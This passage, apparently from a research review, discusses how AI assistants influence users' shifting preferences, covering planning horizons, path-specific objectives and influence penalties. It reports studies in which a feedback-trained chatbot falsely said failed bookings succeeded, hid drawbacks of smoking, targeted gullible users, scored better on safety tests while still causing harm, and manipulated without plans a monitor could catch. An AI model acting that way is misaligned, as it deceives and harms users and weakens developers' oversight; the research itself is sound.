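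Society may also change more slowly, because its norms partly follow what people value. Suppose norms adjust to people as fast as people adjust to norms. Compared with the speed that outside forces alone would produce, society then changes half as fast without any pull from assistants and a third as fast with the default pull.

Tomašev and colleagues connect their result to Pettigrew's. An assistant that learns only from a person's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. They suggest that the assistant should influence the person less when the person has fallen behind, and perhaps update its model of them faster. In simulations of a sudden shift in norms, this let people catch up.

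But to do this, the assistant has to know $E$, and the model assumes that $E$ is always the right direction. If Bob's whole town took up conspiracy theories, his conversion would count as catching up. In effect, $E$ is a privileged reward with society as the trusted self. Tomašev and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, noting that norms can also shift in harmful ways, for example by eroding human rights protections, and that an assistant that held people to their earlier values might then be protective. The equations show that anchoring has a drawback when society is improving, but they can't show whether it is improving. They also haven't been fitted to data on real people.

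An assistant that serves a group has a further reason to change what people want. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, so the assistant could do better by making people's preferences more alike. Judging outcomes by each person's latest wants would reward it for this.

### Helping without a theory

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a correct definition of the best policy when preferences change, but they are "cautiously optimistic". People have no general theory of how to help someone whose wants are changing, yet they help each other in ways that most of them find acceptable. Societies also hold elections, although theorists have proved that no voting system has every property one might want. An assistant might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without an optimum to aim at.

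This is convincing in Bob's case, since few of his friends would need to weigh his future selves to decide not to send him conspiracy videos. But a friend knows things that don't appear in Bob's scores, such as whether the videos are true and how he came to like them. Friends can also ask for reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, so Alice's friends could find out why she now wants fast food.

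The comparison with friends also depends on the helper having no stake in the answer. A friend who earned a commission on burgers would be a worse judge of whether Alice had really changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues note that companies build assistants under commercial pressures that often conflict with users' well-being.

In many ordinary cases, an assistant can find an option that a person would accept both before and after their wants change. When the programmer's client asks for a demo, the assistant could build it without tests and list the ones it skipped, so the programmer could decide about them after Friday.

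## Whether influence is safer modelled or left out

To find an option that the programmer would accept both before and after their wants change, an assistant has to predict how those wants will change. It could use the same prediction to talk the programmer out of wanting tests. Tsoi and colleagues, whose framework has assistants manage people's trust and comfort, call this problem "influential inseparability", meaning that any system that can influence a person's state for the better can also make it worse.

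Tsoi and colleagues still think it is safer to model influence than to leave it out. If manipulating people earns more reward, training may lead an assistant to do it, and designers can't limit an effect that their model leaves out. If the model's state includes the person's trust, designers could cap how fast the assistant changes it, or add a term to the objective that protects the person's autonomy. They leave the details of both to future work.

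Limiting how fast the assistant can change a person's trust wouldn't be enough by itself. If trust runs from 0 to 100 and the assistant may raise it by 2 points a day, trust can rise by 40 points in 20 days. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit the total change as well as the change at each step. Both limits would also hold back trust that the assistant had earned.

The opposing worry is that a planner with a model of the person will use that model to influence them. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal to reward AI systems for whole interactions. Such a system might shape users' beliefs, trust or attention in ways they never endorsed, for instance by withholding information to get better results later. They reply that these risks strengthen the case for studying such systems. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to keep these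 planners away from users until the research is done.

Knowing more about each user could make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows someone's values and emotional weaknesses could tailor its persuasion to them and, over time, shift what they want towards whatever is commercially or politically useful. People who share this worry have proposed making the assistant short-sighted, or stopping it from gaining anything by changing the person.

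### Influence compared with doing nothing

Both sides need a way to tell whether an assistant has changed someone. Carroll and colleagues compare how the person develops with the assistant and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of states the person goes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop})$$

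where $\pi_{noop}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

By this definition, the client's phone call is part of the programmer's natural development. An assistant that kept the programmer wanting tests after the call would be influencing them, even though their wants stayed the same. Influence also doesn't have to be intended. An assistant rewarded only for acting randomly would still be influencing people if its actions happened to change them. Some earlier definitions count only changes that the system can gain from.

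The result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If doing nothing means waiting, the trust that a robot loses by waiting doesn't count as influence, but reassuring the person does. A designer who worried about that loss would have to compare having the robot with having no robot at all.

### What a longer horizon changes

An assistant's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons prevent unwanted influence or cause it, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

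A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's mind, a system that plans over five can't learn to do it. A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, because changing someone often reduces reward at first. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories, for example, is worthwhile only from the third step.

The third effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can reveal the harm that influence does. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which users respond to well at first but which leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user scores ordinary news at 5 and clickbait at 8, and a disillusioned user scores everything at 1. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait totals 9 and showing only news totals 10. The best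 two-step plan is news followed by clickbait, which totals 13. But if the recommender makes a new two-step plan after every step, it only ever carries out the first step of each plan, so it keeps showing news. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

These effects can combine so that influence increases total reward only over a middle range of horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, and one less in each step after that.

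| Steps in the plan | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

A designer who shortened this system's horizon from 20 steps to 10 to make it safer would create the incentive they were trying to remove. Lengthening the horizon can also create a harmful incentive, since a recommender that stops using clickbait because it plans further ahead may then get more reward from making users addicted.

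Carroll and colleagues also prove that some influence always becomes worthwhile if the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers a person with two possible states, where one action by the assistant moves them permanently from the first to the second and nothing happens by chance. The assistant maximises real-time reward, as when it converts Bob. Let $\bar r_{changed}$ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy earns after the change, and $\bar r_{unchanged}$ the highest average available without it. If

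$$\bar r_{changed} - \bar r_{unchanged} > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. The proof relies on the cost of making the change being fixed, while the gain keeps growing. If turning a casual viewer into a devoted fan costs 300 units of reward and then brings in 2 more per day, it pays for itself after 150 days.

The theorem doesn't apply to the clickbait user, who yields less reward once disillusioned, or to the example in the table, where the gains keep falling. The theorem also doesn't imply that the influence is bad, because a student who comes to enjoy practising French could meet the condition as easily as someone who comes to enjoy conspiracy videos.

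A system's horizon can also be longer than it looks. A recommender might choose videos one at a time, each time picking the one it predicts will lead to the most viewing in the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining the predictions on the recommender's own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender comes to behave like a system that plans the whole session. They say YouTube was optimising session viewing time in this way in 2016.

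Horizon length alone can rule out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. It can also make a particular kind of influence unrewarding if the designer already knows when its gains and losses arrive. It can't rule out influence in general, because a single message may be enough to change someone.

### Removing the reward for changing someone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose letting the assistant plan ahead but giving it no credit for results that it gets by changing the person. They call part of the situation "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. The assistant scores each action $a$ as if the delicate part, $Z$, had developed as it would under a default action $\bar a$:

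$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate part would have taken under the default. The action can still earn reward through its other effects.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary planner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so their robot scores its plans as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing the person then doesn't improve a plan's score, and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path, because it still responds to changes in the person's position even though it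 has no incentive to cause them.

An assistant that treated the programmer's trust as delicate would have no reason to flatter them into checking less. It would also lose one reason to explain its fixes, because its score wouldn't include the checking time saved by restoring the programmer's trust.

The method can even encourage harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues group it with natural shifts reward, which they find favours clickbait. With the numbers above, the recommender would score every step as if the user still trusted it, so clickbait would always get 8 and news 5. The score leaves out both the harm to trust and any benefit from changing that trust.

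Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommenders, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed this drift but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if a system with no incentive to change people is unlikely to harm them through side effects, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. It would fail if, for example, the articles someone found most interesting also happened to radicalise them.

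This proposal still requires modelling the person. In its most principled form, designers must predict how the person would develop under the default, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard to observe. A simpler version freezes the person's state at its current value, which works only if that state would have changed little.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) directly limits a recommender's influence by learning a model of how users' preferences respond to recommendations. The model predicts how a new recommender would shift those preferences before deployment, and a penalty discourages departures from shifts that the designers consider safe. In simulations, recommenders with the penalty stayed significantly closer to those safe shifts. This supports Tsoi and colleagues' claim that designers can limit influence once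 they model it, though they still have to decide which shifts are safe.

### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when nobody models influence. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of only one or two rounds.

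Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. The simulation then gave the users who went ahead a good experience, which raised their ratings, though Williams and colleagues admit that this was unrealistic.

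In conversations modelled on therapy, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to identify them from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent on it, and it gave the other users ordinary advice.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could mislead developers. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

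These results are strong evidence against relying on short horizons or on leaving the user out of the model. The chatbot learned to exploit simulated users even though it had no explicit model of them. But the researchers wrote those users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how many real people are exploitable. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot mostly encouraged what users already wanted to do, so its high ratings there don't show that it changed what they wanted.

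### Trials with real users

Trials with real people can measure change against something close to a do-nothing baseline. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot group reported a greater desire to connect with other people on day 7 (an average of 1.95 against 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but the difference was no longer significant by day 21. The trial found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

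*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial and reports 183 participants. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported that it had a larger effect on their dealings with others. The word-game group showed no such pattern. The trial did not randomly assign people to see the chatbot as human, so this pattern is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between groups. A trial of this size could miss small effects, and three weeks may be too short for strong attachments to form.

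*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measures how 1,035 participants' beliefs changed when they discussed everyday questions with AI agents, some of them manipulative. The researchers varied whether an agent's hidden incentive was harmful or helpful and how much the agent personalised its replies. For example, an agent with an incentive to increase dependence might tell an introverted person that it could be the one place they turn to. Data like these could help developers predict when a conversation will change someone's mind, which they would need to do to enforce a cap. The same predictions would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate people.

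### Influence without a plan

Neither trial tests whether a chatbot would plan on its own to influence someone. In the companion trial, any effect could have come from ordinary conversation. In the belief study, the researchers chose the incentives. The robot cars in the earlier driving experiments did plan to influence people, but only because their designers included the driver's beliefs in the quantity the cars optimised.

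Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by letting their trained chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad. Some of its reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it produced distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. A chatbot like this could manipulate people without writing down a plan, so a monitor that checked only for written plans would miss the manipulation.

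*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether language-model agents break rules when this would help them finish a task. They rarely did, and making rule-breaking more useful affected their behaviour more than raising the stakes did. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Its tasks involved using tools rather than changing anyone's mind, so the results are only indirect evidence about manipulation.

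A cap on influence would also have to cover changes that nobody planned. A developer could randomly give programmers one of two versions of a coding assistant, then compare how often each group checks the assistant's code and how many mistakes get through. If one group checked less and missed more mistakes, the developer would have a reason to change that group's version, whether or not the assistant had planned to increase their trust.
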